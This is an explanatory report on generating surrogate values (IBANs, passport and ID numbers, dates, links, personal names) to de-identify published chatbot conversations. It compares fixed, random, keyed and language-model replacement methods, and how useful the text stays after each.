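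An international bank account number (IBAN) starts with a country code and two check digits. To test an IBAN, a program moves the first four characters to the end, replaces each letter with a number (A is 10, B is 11 and so on) and divides the resulting number by 97. The remainder must be 1. Braun and Matthes replaced the bank account numbers in their German contracts with DE75512108001245126199. Moving DE75 to the end and writing 13 for D and 14 for E gives 512108001245126199131475, which leaves a remainder of 1, so this IBAN passes the test. To calculate the check digits for a new IBAN, a program sets them to 00, does the same calculation and subtracts the remainder from 98. In this example the remainder is 23, so the check digits are 75.

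An IBAN can pass the check without belonging to a real account. The first of Faker's sample British IBANs passes, but it has MYNB, apparently four random letters, where a real one has a bank's code. Random letters seldom match a bank's code, so the number looks valid but probably doesn't belong to any account. German IBANs identify the bank by eight digits, and a program can choose eight that no bank uses.

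### Links and email addresses

The organisations that run the internet's naming system have set aside example.com, example.org and example.net, along with every address ending in .example. Nobody can register these, so a surrogate that uses them can't lead to a real person's website or mailbox.

Faker's standard email function uses these domains. Another function generates random Gmail, Yahoo or Hotmail addresses, which may belong to real people. Faker's web addresses combine surnames with common endings such as .com and .info, so some probably lead to real sites. Its random IP addresses may also be in use, although blocks such as 192.0.2.0 to 192.0.2.255 are reserved for documentation.

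Replacing only a link's domain isn't enough. Maria's link was oakfieldclinic.example/staff/m-kowalczyk, and if a program replaced only the domain, her surname would still be in the path. The query string, which follows a question mark in many links, may contain an email address with the @ sign written as %40, which a simple pattern for email addresses won't match. It may also contain a code that logs the reader in as the user. Anyone who has the link to a shared document can often open it.

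A well-designed program therefore splits a link into parts. It replaces the domain unless the site is large and public, swaps any name in the path for its surrogate in the replacement table, and deletes the query string unless the page needs it. The path needs checking even on large public sites, because social media links often contain a user name there.

Braun and Matthes used a simpler method and replaced 231 links with www.example.com. They exempted a list of addresses that could not identify the company behind a contract, such as those of the European Union and payment providers. Replacing the whole link is safer than editing its parts, but a reader can no longer tell whether it led to a returns form or a price list.

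### Passports and national identity numbers

The simplest way to replace a document number is to swap each letter for a random letter and each digit for a random digit. This turns XQ1234567 into something like XT7045518, which is good enough for a number in the middle of a sentence.

Replacing the passport number alone isn't enough when someone pastes in the text of a scanned passport. Two lines at the bottom of the photo page repeat the holder's name, nationality, passport number, birth date and sex, and the expiry date. A check digit follows the passport number. To calculate it, a program gives the letters values from A = 10 to Z = 35, multiplies the nine characters by 7, 3 and 1 in rotation, adds the results and keeps the last digit of the sum. If XT7045518 replaces XQ1234567, the sum changes from 397 to 388, so the check digit must change from 7 to 8. Leaving the old 7 would make the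 line invalid and reveal a clue to the real number.

Scans also make names harder to find. The lines at the bottom print Maria's name in capitals, surname first, with filler characters instead of spaces. The software that reads the scan may mistake a 0 for an O. A detector could easily find the name at the top of the page and miss it at the bottom.

Some national identity numbers contain facts about the holder. A Polish one begins with the birth date, and its tenth digit shows the holder's sex. A surrogate needs a new birth date that fits any age mentioned in the conversation, and a tenth digit that matches the sex suggested by the surrogate name. A program that copies only the number's format may produce an impossible birth date, such as the 48th of a month.

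A random valid identity number is also quite likely to be real. Polish identity numbers allow for 10,000 people per birth date, and Poland had about 1,900 births a day in the mid-1980s, so nearly one in five valid numbers with a birth date from those years belongs to somebody. The chance is higher for US Social Security numbers. The Social Security Administration never issues numbers that begin with 000, 666 or 9, or that have 00 in the middle or 0000 at the end. It has issued more than 450 million of the remaining 889 million or so, so a random well-formed number has a better than even chance of being, or having been, a real person's.

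Fakerer's *Faker.Gov.Us* documents a function that returns random Social Security numbers. A publisher who used such a function on a large dataset could put strangers' real numbers into thousands of users' conversations. Numbers that begin with 666 are safer. Some numbers that begin with 9 are in use, because the US tax authority assigns them to people who have no Social Security number.

A real number used as a sample can cause trouble for decades. In 1938 an American wallet maker printed a company secretary's real Social Security number on a sample card, and over the years more than 40,000 people gave it as their own.

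Replacing only part of a number leaves clues about the original number and its holder. For *Creating a Live, Public Short Message Service Corpus*, Chen and Kan (2011) collected almost 58,000 text messages in English and Chinese. In identity and membership numbers, their program replaced the digits with a code and kept the letters at either end, so U2003322X became U, a code and X. In a Singaporean identity number, the first letter distinguishes citizens and permanent residents from foreigners, and the last is a check letter calculated from the digits.

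### Dates

Programs usually shift dates instead of inventing new ones. BRATsynthetic adds a random number to both dates and ages. Moving all of one person's dates by the same amount keeps the order of events and the time between them. Suppose Maria paid for the heater on Monday 3 March 2025 and the bank refused her claim on 17 March. If both dates move back 41 days, she paid on 21 January and the bank refused on 4 February, still two weeks later.

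But 21 January 2025 was a Tuesday, so "Monday 21 January" shows that somebody moved the date. An offset of minus 42 days avoids this, because multiples of seven preserve weekdays. However, using only multiples of seven leaves 104 possible offsets within a year in either direction, instead of 730. A large offset can also put messages in the wrong season. For example, Maria could be buying a heater in July while people in other messages complain about the snow.

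A date like 3/4 means 4 March to an American and 3 April to a British user, so a program that reads it in the wrong format shifts it to the wrong day. Public events are harder to handle because they can reveal the offset. If Maria mentions that the heater arrived on election day, anybody can look up the real date, work out how far it was shifted and correct all her other dates. Giving each date its own offset prevents this, but it can put events out of order, so that the bank refuses her claim before she has paid.

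### Valid-looking or obviously fake

Surrogate phone numbers that can't belong to anybody are the safest for strangers, but software can recognise them. Debian's *Number::Phone::UK*, the manual for a free programming library, describes a function called is_drama that tests whether a British number is meant for fiction. Anyone could use it to filter out the surrogates and examine the phone numbers that remain.

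Surrogate card numbers that fail the Luhn check make it easier to find real ones that the detector missed. Suppose a dataset contains 1,000 surrogate card numbers and 10 missed real ones. If every surrogate passes the check, a reader who picks a card number at random has about a 1 percent chance of picking a real one. If the program chose all sixteen digits of each surrogate at random, about 100 surrogates would pass. A reader who kept only the passing numbers would then have about a 9 percent chance of picking a real one. If the program deliberately made every surrogate fail, only the 10 real numbers would pass.

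The publisher can run the same test before release. A program can list every number that passes the check and isn't a known surrogate, and reviewers can look at each one. Obviously fake values are therefore a better choice for cards, bank accounts and identity numbers than they first appear. The test helps less with phone numbers, which have no check digit and are easy to confuse with order numbers.

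Valid-looking values move some of the risk to strangers. If a surrogate phone number is in use, a conversation about debt or an abortion now seems to be that of the person who has the number. BRATsynthetic puts a notice at the top of each file saying that any match with a real person is unintentional. Osborne and colleagues added it to reduce legal risk, but it doesn't prevent anyone from calling the number.

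Publishers should use reserved values where they exist, as they do for phone numbers and links. Valid random card numbers are reasonable if the program keeps only the first digit of the original. Generating valid random Social Security numbers is a bad idea because more than half would be real.

### Four ways of choosing the value

A program can replace every identifier of a given type with the same fixed value, as Braun and Matthes did. It can draw a random value each time it needs a new one, as BRATsynthetic does using Faker. It can also calculate the replacement from the real value with a secret key, as Chen and Kan did for the phone numbers of senders and recipients. Alternatively, a language model can rewrite the sentence, a method that Jiang, Araújo and colleagues tested at Google DeepMind in *Generative Data Refinement* (2025).

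| Method | Example | Does the same real number always get the same replacement? | Could the replacement be a real person's? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed value | Braun and Matthes | Yes, but so does every other number | Only if the fixed value is real |
| Random draw | Osborne and colleagues | Only with a replacement table | Yes, outside reserved ranges |
| Keyed mapping | Chen and Kan | Yes, while the key stays the same | Yes, if the result looks like a phone number |
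| Language model rewrite | Jiang and colleagues | Not reliably | Unlikely with obvious fakes, possible with realistic values |

Fixed values make leaks easy to find. Braun and Matthes replaced 117 phone numbers with 00 00 12345678, 120 email addresses with hello@example.com and 279 postcodes with 00000. Any other phone number in the text is one that the software missed or left in on purpose, and both the publisher and an attacker can search for it. Some of their values are obviously fake, such as 00000, which is not a real German postcode, but their tax number, DE398517849, and their IBAN have correct check digits. Fixed values also remove the distinction between different people's details. If Maria gives her own number and her manager's, both become the same number, and "ring her, not me" stops making sense.

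Drawing the replacement number at random keeps it unrelated to the original. BRATsynthetic handles 27 categories, but some cover several kinds of identifier. It replaces Social Security numbers, medical record numbers and vehicle registrations with general ID numbers, and fax numbers with phone numbers. In a speed test on a desktop computer, the program processed 28,547 documents containing 1.7 million identifiers in about 21 seconds.

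Random generators start from a number called a seed, and the same seed always produces the same values. Faker's documentation demonstrates this with seed 0. A publisher has to keep the seed secret, because anyone with the seed and the program could regenerate the surrogates and see which values in the dataset are not among them. Osborne and colleagues also warn that their program and Faker are public, so an attacker can look up the lists that supply names and places. Random dates and ID numbers don't have this second weakness.

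### Keyed mappings and the ten-digit hash

Chen and Kan encrypted senders' and recipients' phone numbers so that the same number always produced the same code and researchers could see which messages came from the same phone. They replaced numbers, dates and links inside the messages with labels. Encryption is convenient for large datasets because many computers with the same key will give a phone number the same replacement without sharing a replacement table.

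The key has to stay secret. Chen and Kan's Android app replaced phone numbers on the contributor's own phone, before the messages reached the researchers, but a key stored in an app is hard to hide. The app also used DES, an outdated encryption method with keys of only 56 bits. In 1998 a purpose-built machine found a DES key in under three days by trying possible keys.

Some publishers use a hash instead. A hash function needs no key and turns any input into a meaningless-looking code of fixed length, and nobody knows how to reverse a good one. But a ten-digit phone number has only 10 billion possible values. A computer that calculates 10 million hashes a second can try every number in about 17 minutes and find the one that matches the code in the dataset. A modern graphics card needs only seconds. Stored at 40 bytes each, the results take up 400 gigabytes, and the same table works on every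 dataset that used the same function.

Salting, which adds random text to each number before hashing it, makes a stored table useless. But if the publisher releases the salt with the data, the 17-minute search still works. A secret key prevents the search, because a 128-bit key has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values, and trying them at 10 billion a second would take about 10²¹ years.

The hashed IP addresses in WildChat have the same problem. There are only 4.3 billion possible IPv4 addresses, so trying them all at the slower speed would take about seven minutes, unless the publishers included a secret key in the hash.

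Format-preserving encryption turns one ten-digit phone number into another, whereas a hash or ordinary encryption produces output that doesn't look like a phone number. But the new number may belong to a stranger, and anyone who has the key can recover the original.

### Generative Data Refinement

Jiang and colleagues wanted to train on private text without discarding every document that a detector flags. They gave Gemini Pro 1.5, a language model, one sentence at a time, with the same prompt for every type of identifier. In the prompt, they told the model to replace personal data with "obviously fake" strings of the same length, such as 12345 or abcdef, and to leave other sentences unchanged.

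The test used more than 20,000 sentences containing 108 types of identifier, from passport numbers to access keys. A program generated each identifier in the right format with correct check digits, and a language model wrote the sentence around it. For identifiers made only of digits, the test also included the same number in a harmless sentence, so that a method couldn't succeed by looking at the digits alone. For example, one number appeared both as a passport number and as the litres of water in a lake on Mars.

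| Method | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial detection service | 53% | 52% |
| Gemini Pro 1.5 rewrite | 99% | 80% |

With equal numbers of personal and harmless uses, these figures imply that the commercial service flagged roughly half of each, so it barely distinguished between them. Gemini replaced almost all the identifiers but also changed roughly a quarter of the harmless numbers. In real conversations, that could corrupt a measurement in a physics homework question, and a changed number, unlike a label, gives the reader no sign of the error. Precision would probably be lower on real conversations, which contain many more harmless numbers than identifiers.

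The model didn't always follow the instruction about length. In the published examples, a 40-character access token became a string of 34 characters. Its obvious fakes are also repetitive. One Croatian identity number became 12345678910, which has the wrong check digit, and an account number in another sentence became 12345678901. Each sentence went to the model separately, so nothing ensured that a number got the same replacement each time or that different numbers got different replacements.

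In a second experiment, Jiang and colleagues asked a language model to use realistic replacement values. They generated 10,000 descriptions of invented companies and told the model to treat each company's next chief executive as private and the current one as public. A small model trained on the rewritten text correctly answered 25 percent of questions about public facts, compared with 32 percent after training on the original. It answered none of the questions about private facts correctly. The commercial service had removed every name, and a model trained on its output answered neither kind of question correctly. A detector identifies values by type, while a language model can follow instructions about which names are private.

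A language model asked for realistic values may reproduce genuine numbers memorised from its training text, a risk that asking for a placeholder such as 12345 avoids. When a program draws the digits at random, the publisher can at least calculate how often a surrogate will match a real number.

The team also ran the method on 1.2 million lines of public program code. It agreed with human experts on individual lines much more often than the commercial service did, and it found some identifying web addresses and storage names that the experts had missed. But it left some hash codes unchanged, and it made mistakes that break programs. In one case it replaced the name of a variable, which the program uses to look up a value, with a made-up device number.

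The other drawback is the processing required. Jiang and colleagues estimate that rewriting a dataset could, at worst, take about a third of the computing needed to train a model on it. Smaller models found nearly as many identifiers as larger ones but changed more harmless numbers. After training on 10,000 example sentences, a small version of Gemini did better than the large one on both measures, so a publisher with enough examples may not need the large model.

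## Replacing names with names drawn from lists

A program can generate a phone number from random digits, but random letters don't make a convincing name, so most programs draw names from a list. Deciding which words in a conversation refer to the same person, and which names to leave unchanged, is harder.

Many of the rules for replacing names go back to the 2014 i2b2 shared task, a competition in which research teams tested de-identification software on the same 1,304 hospital records. The organisers first replaced the real identifiers with surrogates by using name lists and shifting initials and dates. Trienes, Trieschnigg and colleagues (2020), in *Comparing Rule-based, Feature-based and Deep Neural Methods for De-identification*, adapted the procedure to Dutch health records, where names made up 55 percent of all identifiers. They then read every surrogate to check that the text still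 made sense. Chen, Jonnagaddala and colleagues, in *Generation of Surrogates for De-Identification of Electronic Health Records*, adapted it to Australian pathology reports.

### Where the lists come from

Statistics offices count names, so their tables are a common source of replacement names. *A textual dataset of de-identified health records in Spanish and Catalan* relies partly on lists from Spain's National Statistics Institute, and Trienes and colleagues used a list of the 10,000 most common Dutch names. Faker has lists for many countries, but they vary in length. According to *Veil-Then-Reveal* (Elmahallawy, Shaaban and Carroll, 2026), the American list has 381 women's names, 322 men's names and 1,000 surnames, while the Romanian list has only 39 surnames.

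The organisers of an earlier i2b2 challenge shuffled the syllables of US Census names. The resulting names rarely belong to anybody, but they look odd, which might make them easier for software to detect. To check, *Improved de-identification of physician notes through integrative modeling* replaced them with the names of random US patent inventors, and its software did about as well as before. However, every inventor's name belongs to a real person. *Automated de-identification of free-text medical records* also took names from public lists, but recombined the first and last names.

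A publisher can also collect names from its own dataset. These names reflect the right mix of ages and origins, but giving one user's full name to another makes the first user seem to have written the second user's messages. It is safer to use the collected names as a database for rejecting any surrogate that matches a user's full name. Stanford Medicine's software uses a similar database of known names to help find names in hospital notes.

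### Uniform, weighted and matched draws

The simplest program gives every name on the list an equal chance, so rare names appear as often as common ones. The results also depend heavily on what the list contains. Elmahallawy and colleagues merged the city lists of several countries into one list of 21,396, with 16,529 from the Italian list. About three in four of their surrogate cities are therefore Italian, and in their example Paris becomes Paesana.

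Drawing names by their frequency in the population produces more natural text than drawing them uniformly, but more people end up with the same surrogate. If a list has 1,000 names and half the population has one of the 100 most common, the chance that two particular people get the same name rises from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 360.

Replacing a name with one of the same gender keeps pronouns and phrases like "my sister" correct. Chen and colleagues look up each first name in a list of men's names and a list of women's names. If it is on both or neither, the program picks a gender at random, so a woman named Robin may become Peter while the text still calls her "she". Matching also reveals the person's gender. Chen and colleagues consider this useful to researchers who have no other record of gender. But chatbot users mostly write "I", so the replacement name may be the only sign that the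 writer is a woman.

First names go in and out of fashion, so a retired woman's surrogate name should be one that was popular when she was born. A program could match names to ages using the US Social Security Administration's published name counts by year of birth. But a reader could then guess roughly how old she is from the surrogate, even if she never mentioned her age.

Matching language and ethnicity is more sensitive. *The Stanford Medicine data science ecosystem for clinical and translational research* (Callahan, Ashley and colleagues, 2023) reports that Stanford's software matched gender but not ethnicity. With such software, a Mr Nguyen whose daughter interprets for him from Vietnamese could become Mr O'Brien. *Joanna Reyes* has the same flaw, because a reader couldn't tell from the name why she might ask a chatbot for Polish Christmas recipes. *Privacy- and Utility-Preserving NLP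 with Anonymized Data* (2023) describes a program that avoids such mismatches by drawing people of the same gender and language of origin from Wikidata, a public database.

But a reader can infer from a Polish surrogate that Maria probably has a Polish name. If one resident in 50 has such a name, that narrows the 80 night nurses in her town to one or two. European law also gives extra protection to data that reveals ethnic origin. In published conversations, what people say about their recipes and holidays will often reveal their origin anyway, and matching the surrogate to it then adds little risk. Where the text doesn't reveal it, an unmatched name is safer.

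Some programs also match initials. Chen and colleagues move every initial a fixed number of letters along the alphabet, so with a shift of two, John Smith gets a name with the initials L. U., and "JS" elsewhere in the report becomes "LU". But surnames in S are very common and surnames in U are rare, so many people share a few surrogates. There are only 25 possible shifts, and a reader who learns one real initial can work out the rest. Chen and colleagues draw a new shift for each document and consider the remaining risk negligible because it exposes only initials. That is too optimistic for Maria, since "M. K." would probably single out one of 80 night nurses.

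### One person, many forms of a name

People rarely write a name the same way every time, and each form needs a matching form of the surrogate.

| In the conversation | After substitution |
|---|---|
| Maria Kowalczyk | Joanna Reyes |
| Kowalczyk, Maria | Reyes, Joanna |
| Ms Kowalczyk | Ms Reyes |
| MARIA | JOANNA |
| Marysia (a Polish short form of Maria) | Joasia (a Polish short form of Joanna) |
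| Kowalcyzk (a typing mistake) | Reyse |

*Towards De-identification of Legal Texts* (2019) points out that readers can't tell the people in a story apart if a program replaces every name with "X". To give each person one substitute, the program must work out which names refer to the same person. Peter Szolovits, a computer scientist who worked on the 2014 i2b2 surrogates, argued on a software mailing list in 2019 that the same system should therefore handle both detection and replacement. If a detector turns every name into "[person]", a later program can't determine which labels stand for the same person.

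A replacement table that stores whole strings can give one person several fake names. CuratorKIT (Bhattacharjee, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), a free tool for preparing training data, gives the same string the same fake name throughout a training example. But "Ms Kowalczyk" and "Maria Kowalczyk" are different strings, so Maria could appear to be two people. The program in *Veil-Then-Reveal* ignores capitals and extra spaces, so "Marie Curie" and "MARIE CURIE" both become Ágnes Orosz. But "Marie" alone becomes Taru, and Pierre Curie becomes Carlo Krogh, hiding the fact that Marie and Pierre share a surname.

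A better table has an entry for each person and stores the title, first name and surname separately. The program replaces each part and keeps the original order and capitalization. If Maria's husband has the same surname, his also becomes Reyes.

Chen and colleagues match names using a key made of the first two letters of the first name and the first two of the surname. John Smith becomes JOSM, and "J Smith" becomes J SM, with a space for the missing letter. If more than half the letters in two keys agree, the program treats them as one person. Matching on initials alone would confuse John Smith with Jack Scott, and matching on full names would treat John and Johnny as different people.

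The key for Maria Kowalczyk is MAKO. Misspelling her surname as "Kowalcyzk" gives the same key because the mistake comes after the second letter, although Chen and colleagues list misspellings in general as a weakness. But if her husband is named Marek Kowalczyk, his key is also MAKO, and the program would merge the couple into one person. The method suits pathology reports, which name few people, better than conversations about families.

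Matching nicknames to full names takes a dictionary, because some pairs, such as Bob and Robert, don't begin with the same letters. In Szolovits's example, Joseph is replaced with Robert, so "Joe" has to become "Bob". Names also change between languages. *ParaNames* (2022), a collection of names in many languages, includes a Konstantinos who is Konstantyn in Polish, and reports that such changes were difficult to separate from nicknames.

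To catch misspellings, a program can count how many letters must change to turn one name into another. This also produces false matches, because different surnames can be one letter apart, such as Kowalczuk and Kowalczyk. If both appear in full several times, they probably belong to two people, while a form that appears once is more likely a mistake.

### How much text the table covers

The replacement table can cover anything from a single mention to the whole dataset. In the example below, Maria has two conversations with the chatbot.

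| Scope | Card dispute in March | Question about dogs in June | When the publisher can discard the table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each mention | Kim, then Nisha, then Cathy | Hannah, then Lin | No table needed |
| Conversation | Joanna Reyes | Helen Marsh | After each conversation |
| User | Joanna Reyes | Joanna Reyes | After the user's last conversation |
| Whole corpus | Joanna Reyes, also when other users mention her | Joanna Reyes | After the last conversation in the dataset |

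Osborne and colleagues compared ways to replace a name that recurs within a single document. In their example, a note mentions Sandy six times. A consistent program writes Sara each time, and a random one writes six different names. A mixed program picks a new name about half the time and writes Sara, Sara, Ann, Maria, Maria, Maria. Varying the names is meant to make a missed real name less conspicuous, but it also keeps a reader from telling how many people the note is about.

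*Cloaked Classifiers* (2024) instead used a single pseudonym table for texts in Arabic, French and English, so that a person or organisation keeps the same pseudonym in all three. This helps researchers follow who is discussing whom. In a chatbot dataset, such a table would also give everyone named Maria Kowalczyk the same surrogate, making conversations about any of them easy to link.

One table per conversation is a sensible default for published chats, because each conversation makes sense by itself and the surrogates don't connect it to others. Researchers studying how a person's use of a chatbot changes over months need one table per user.

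CuratorKIT resets its table of replacements after every sample to prevent linkage between samples. If a publisher splits a long conversation into several samples, the same person's name will change partway through the conversation.

*Veil-Then-Reveal* describes a program that runs on a user's own device and hides personal data from a chatbot company. At the start of each session, it derives a new secret key from a master key. It uses the session key and the real name to calculate a position on a name list, and the name at that position becomes the surrogate. Marie Curie becomes Ágnes Orosz in one session and Lucie Musil in another. The program stores each real name and its surrogate in a table so that it can put the real names back into the chatbot's answer, and erases the table when the session ends.

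Once the publisher discards the table linking real names to their replacements, nobody, including a thief, an employee or a court, can use it to look up who Joanna Reyes was or to connect her conversations. But discarding the table achieves little if the publisher keeps the original conversations, since anyone with both versions can match them by the sentences that didn't change. The publisher also needs to discard any key used to choose the replacements, since anyone who has it can test every name on a census list to see which ones produce a given replacement.

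Discarding the table has drawbacks too. If Maria later asks the publisher to delete her conversations, the publisher may not be able to find them. The publisher also can't use the same surrogate for her in new conversations. Stanford Medicine keeps its equivalent of the table, a record of each patient's random identifier and date shift, in a secure place that few staff can access. Keeping it lets Stanford add new records without giving existing patients new identifiers.

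### Names that aren't personal data

Some names are also ordinary words, such as June, Grace and Will. If the table turns June into Helen and the program replaces the word everywhere, "8 June" becomes "8 Helen". Beskorovainyi (2026), in *Reversible Pseudonymisation of Documents Sent to External LLMs*, had to allow for this even when counting leaks, because a month left in a document would have counted as a missed name. Medical terms such as "Wilson's disease" cause the same problem. *Automatic end-to-end De-identification* (2019) recommends hand-written rules for such terms and a manual check afterwards.

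Replacing only the passages the detector marked avoids these errors, but it leaves any mention the detector missed. A program can do better by searching the conversation again for every name in its table. It can safely replace an unusual name like Kowalczyk wherever it appears and send ambiguous ones like "June" to a reviewer.

Sentences that mention public figures often depend on those names for their meaning. If a user asks whether Marie Curie's notebooks are still radioactive, replacing her name with Ágnes Orosz makes the question meaningless. In one example from *Veil-Then-Reveal*, a user asks which university courses would help them become a technical leader at Boeing. The program changes Boeing to Lopez-Melton, so the chatbot can no longer use what it knows about aircraft manufacturers.

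*TuGeBiC* (2022), a collection of conversations in Turkish and German, leaves the names of celebrities such as the pop singer Mustafa Sandal unchanged. A program could do this with a list of famous people, but it would also keep the names of private people who have the same names. A celebrity's name can also identify the user, for example if the user says they work as a named film star's driver. Whether to replace a name should depend on whether the user is discussing somebody's public life or has a personal connection to them, and a language model can judge that better than a program using a list.

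Fictional characters cause similar trouble. Many of the names in WildChat belong to them. Replacing Sherlock Holmes in a detective story protects nobody and makes the story worse. Replacing a character that the user invented does little harm if the table is consistent. Since people also write classmates and former partners into stories, an unfamiliar name in a story should get a surrogate.

### Names inside email addresses, usernames and other languages

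A program that replaces Maria Kowalczyk in the text also has to change her email address, which begins m.kowalczyk84@, and the 84 may be her birth year. *Veil-Then-Reveal* chooses the names in email addresses independently of the person's surrogate name. One of its examples is piersanti.madden@proton.me, which could be a real mailbox. If the address is instead built from Maria's surrogate name and a reserved domain, as in j.reyes27@example.com, it still matches her name in the text, and mail sent to it can't reach a stranger.

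Usernames are harder because they can contain almost anything. A name like nightnurse_mk84 reveals Maria's job, her initials and perhaps her birth year. People also reuse usernames on several websites, so one search may find her. Replacing the whole username is safer than changing part of it. In *Cloaked Classifiers*, the annotators altered some characters in certain usernames, but a reader may be able to guess the original from what remains.

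In many languages, names change their endings with their role in the sentence. In Polish, "Marii" can mean both "Maria's" and "to Maria", but the corresponding forms of Joanna are "Joanny" and "Joannie". A program that replaces "Marii" with a form of Joanna therefore has to work out the name's role in the sentence. Beskorovainyi tested software that replaced names with labels and, after a language model had used the labels in a summary or letter, put the real names back. In English it restored at least 99 percent of all labels correctly, but in Russian only 94.6 percent of name labels, mainly because it produced wrong forms of surnames. Inserting a surrogate name into a Russian sentence poses the same difficulty.

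*JRC-Names* (2013) describes generating the possible endings of names in advance, separately for each language, including the Slovene forms of "Tony Blair". A substitution program could do the same for every name on its list.

Turkish suffixes change their vowels to match the last vowel of the name. *TuGeBiC* therefore uses pseudonyms chosen by hand to have the same kind of vowel in the last syllable, so that the suffixes still fit. The pseudonyms also keep the first letter of the real name, so one woman whose name began with G became Gülsen. The text reads well, but anyone who knows how the pseudonyms were chosen learns the real initial and has far fewer names to consider.

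### Two people with the same surrogate

If a program draws first names at random from a list of 1,000, any two people have a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting the same name. As with the 1,000 reserved British mobile numbers, the chance that at least two people share a name grows quickly with the number of people. It is 1 percent for five people, 4 percent for ten and 17 percent for twenty. A conversation about a wedding or an office could easily mention ten people by first name.

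Many real lists are shorter than 1,000 names, and matching gender shortens them further. The table below gives the chance that at least two of ten women get the same surrogate name when the names come from the Faker lists in *Veil-Then-Reveal*.

| List | Women's first names | Chance of a match among ten women |
|---|---|---|
| German | 1,003 | 4% |
| American | 381 | 11% |
| French | 127 | 30% |
| Hungarian | 100 | 37% |

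Full names collide much less often, because 1,000 first names and 1,000 surnames make a million combinations. For first names, the program can check its table and draw again if somebody else already has the surrogate. The program in *Veil-Then-Reveal* does this, and it produced no collisions in a test with 16,405 detected items. A competing method without this check produced 875 collisions, all among names. Drawing again works well within one conversation, but a table for a whole corpus would use up a list of 1,000 first names after 1,000 people.

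Replacing names one after another can also merge two people. Suppose Maria has a sister named Joanna. If the program first changes every Maria to Joanna and then every Joanna to Helen, both sisters become Helen. Making all the replacements in one pass prevents this. The program should also avoid surrogates that already appear in the conversation, in case the detector missed Joanna's name.

### Surrogates that match real people

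Any realistic full name probably belongs to somebody. This usually matters less than it does for a phone number, because a stranger can't find one particular person from a name alone. It becomes a danger when the other details also fit that person. Suppose one woman in 500,000 has the same full name as a given surrogate. Then there is about a 1 in 6,000 chance that one of the 80 night nurses in Maria's town has it. In 100,000 conversations with details as specific as Maria's, about 16 would seem to come from a real person who never wrote them.

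Combining first names and surnames at random produces fewer matches with real people than copying full names from a register, although some combinations will still be real people's names. A program can reject combinations that belong to famous people, such as Taylor Swift. Rare surnames need the most care, because a surrogate with a surname that only one family uses points to that family. Leaving such surnames off the list protects those families, but then any rare surname in the released text is more likely to be a real one that the detector missed.

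## How useful the conversations remain after substitution

The main argument for surrogates over masks is that the text still reads naturally, so people can study it and train models on it. In most tests, surrogates work better than deleting identifiers, but their advantage over well-designed labels is smaller. A surrogate can also put a false fact into a conversation.

### Customer-service conversations

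Albanese and colleagues tested their substitution method on the Action-Based Conversation Dataset, which has more than 10,000 conversations between customers and support agents. The personal data in it is invented, so the researchers knew where every identifier was. They compared substitution by two language models, GPT-oss and DeepSeek-r1, with Presidio, with Google's detection service, and with an older method that targets words that are hard for a language model to predict. One version of that method deletes the words and the other replaces them with similar ones.

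Researchers used GPT-3.5 to answer questions about 50 of the cleaned conversations, such as what the customer's name was, and checked whether the answers matched those for the original text. They also trained a small language model to predict from the cleaned version alone how positive or negative each original conversation was, on a scale from −1 to 1.

| Method | Identifiers removed | Correct answers to questions that depend on an identifier | Average prediction error |
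|---|---|---|---|
| Presidio | 56% | 52% | 0.030 |
| Google | 65% | 36% | 0.032 |
| Older method, words deleted | 98% | 26% | 0.417 |
| Older method, words replaced | 98% | 75% | 0.055 |
| GPT-oss | 99% | 96% | 0.029 |
| DeepSeek-r1 | 99% | 93% | 0.038 |

The fairest comparison is between the two versions of the older method, because they remove the same share of identifiers. The version that replaces the words had a prediction error of 0.055, compared with 0.417 for the version that deletes them. But deletion is the crudest kind of masking, since it doesn't show that a name was there. No method in the test combined near-complete detection with labels such as [NAME], so the results can't show that surrogates work better than labels.

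The prediction task was also easy because the scores came from VADER, a program that rates text mainly by its emotional words. Changing a name from Maria to Joanna hardly affects those scores. Presidio did almost as well as GPT-oss, partly because it left 44 percent of the identifiers in place.

The team reversed the substitution before comparing answers, so "Joanna Reyes" would count as a correct answer for "Maria Kowalczyk". This is a fair test for a company that keeps the substitution table and sends substituted text to an outside chatbot, but a researcher who downloads a published dataset doesn't have the table and can't reverse the substitution.

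### Replacements predicted from context

A masked language model is trained to predict hidden words from the surrounding text, so it is a natural choice for filling the gaps left by removed identifiers. It normally fills a gap with a single token, which is too short for most names and dates. Multi-token completion also lets the model choose from a list of whole phrases. Madaan and colleagues ran their detector over Wikipedia, collected about 135,000 phrases of the kind it marks as sensitive, and trained a model to fit them into sentences.

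In one court judgment, interest runs from 23 October 1996. One substitution method changed the date to "30 June", while a version of that method with a list of ordinary noun phrases chose "Michaelmas". A simpler method that always fills in three tokens produced "1- date".

People with legal jobs compared the four methods on 300 sentences, with five raters for each sentence. They chose the new method as the best 34 percent of the time and the worst 18 percent. They chose the least popular method as the best 19 percent of the time and the worst 34 percent. Agreement on the best replacement was low (0.20, where 0 is chance), often because two methods gave similar text. The raters did not see a masked version, so the ratings only show which kind of surrogate reads best.

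Madaan and colleagues also trained models on the original, substituted and masked text. Perplexity in the table below measures how poorly a language model predicts a text, so lower is better.

| Test | Original | Surrogates | Masked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising court judgments (word overlap with a reference summary, higher is better) | 40.5 | 39.2 | 38.9 |
| Predicting real judgments (perplexity) | 14.6 | 16.2 | 16.3 |
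| Naturalness of the text the trained model writes (perplexity) | 5.1 | 7.2 | 12.2 |
| Working out which words in hospital notes refer to the same person or thing (F1) | 0.71 | 0.62 | 0.51 |

Surrogates were clearly better than masks only in the third test. In the first two, the differences were within the margin of error. In the last test, the score for masked text varied by about 0.14 between training runs, which is more than the gap between masks and surrogates. Poor surrogates were worse than masks in the naturalness test, where the two simpler filling methods scored 25.9 and 29.3.

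### What a model can learn from surrogates

The case for surrogates is strongest when the model has to learn what personal data looks like. Sadani and Kumar (2026), in *Locale-Conditioned Few-Shot Prompting Mitigates Demonstration Regurgitation in On-Device PII Substitution*, trained a small program to find personal data in invented payslips, tax forms and bank statements, and tested it on unaltered documents. Its F1 was 0.96 after training on 400 original documents, 0.66 after training on documents with Faker's surrogates, and zero after training on documents with labels, because a program that has seen only labels marked as personal data learns to look for labels.

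Surrogates from a small language model made the text more natural but worse for training. On a smaller set of 160 documents, F1 was 0.35 with these surrogates and 0.51 with Faker's. The language model kept copying names from the examples in its prompt, so it used only 10 different names for 274 mentions. Faker used 31, also few, probably because the program reset Faker to the same seed for each document. More variety might raise both scores.

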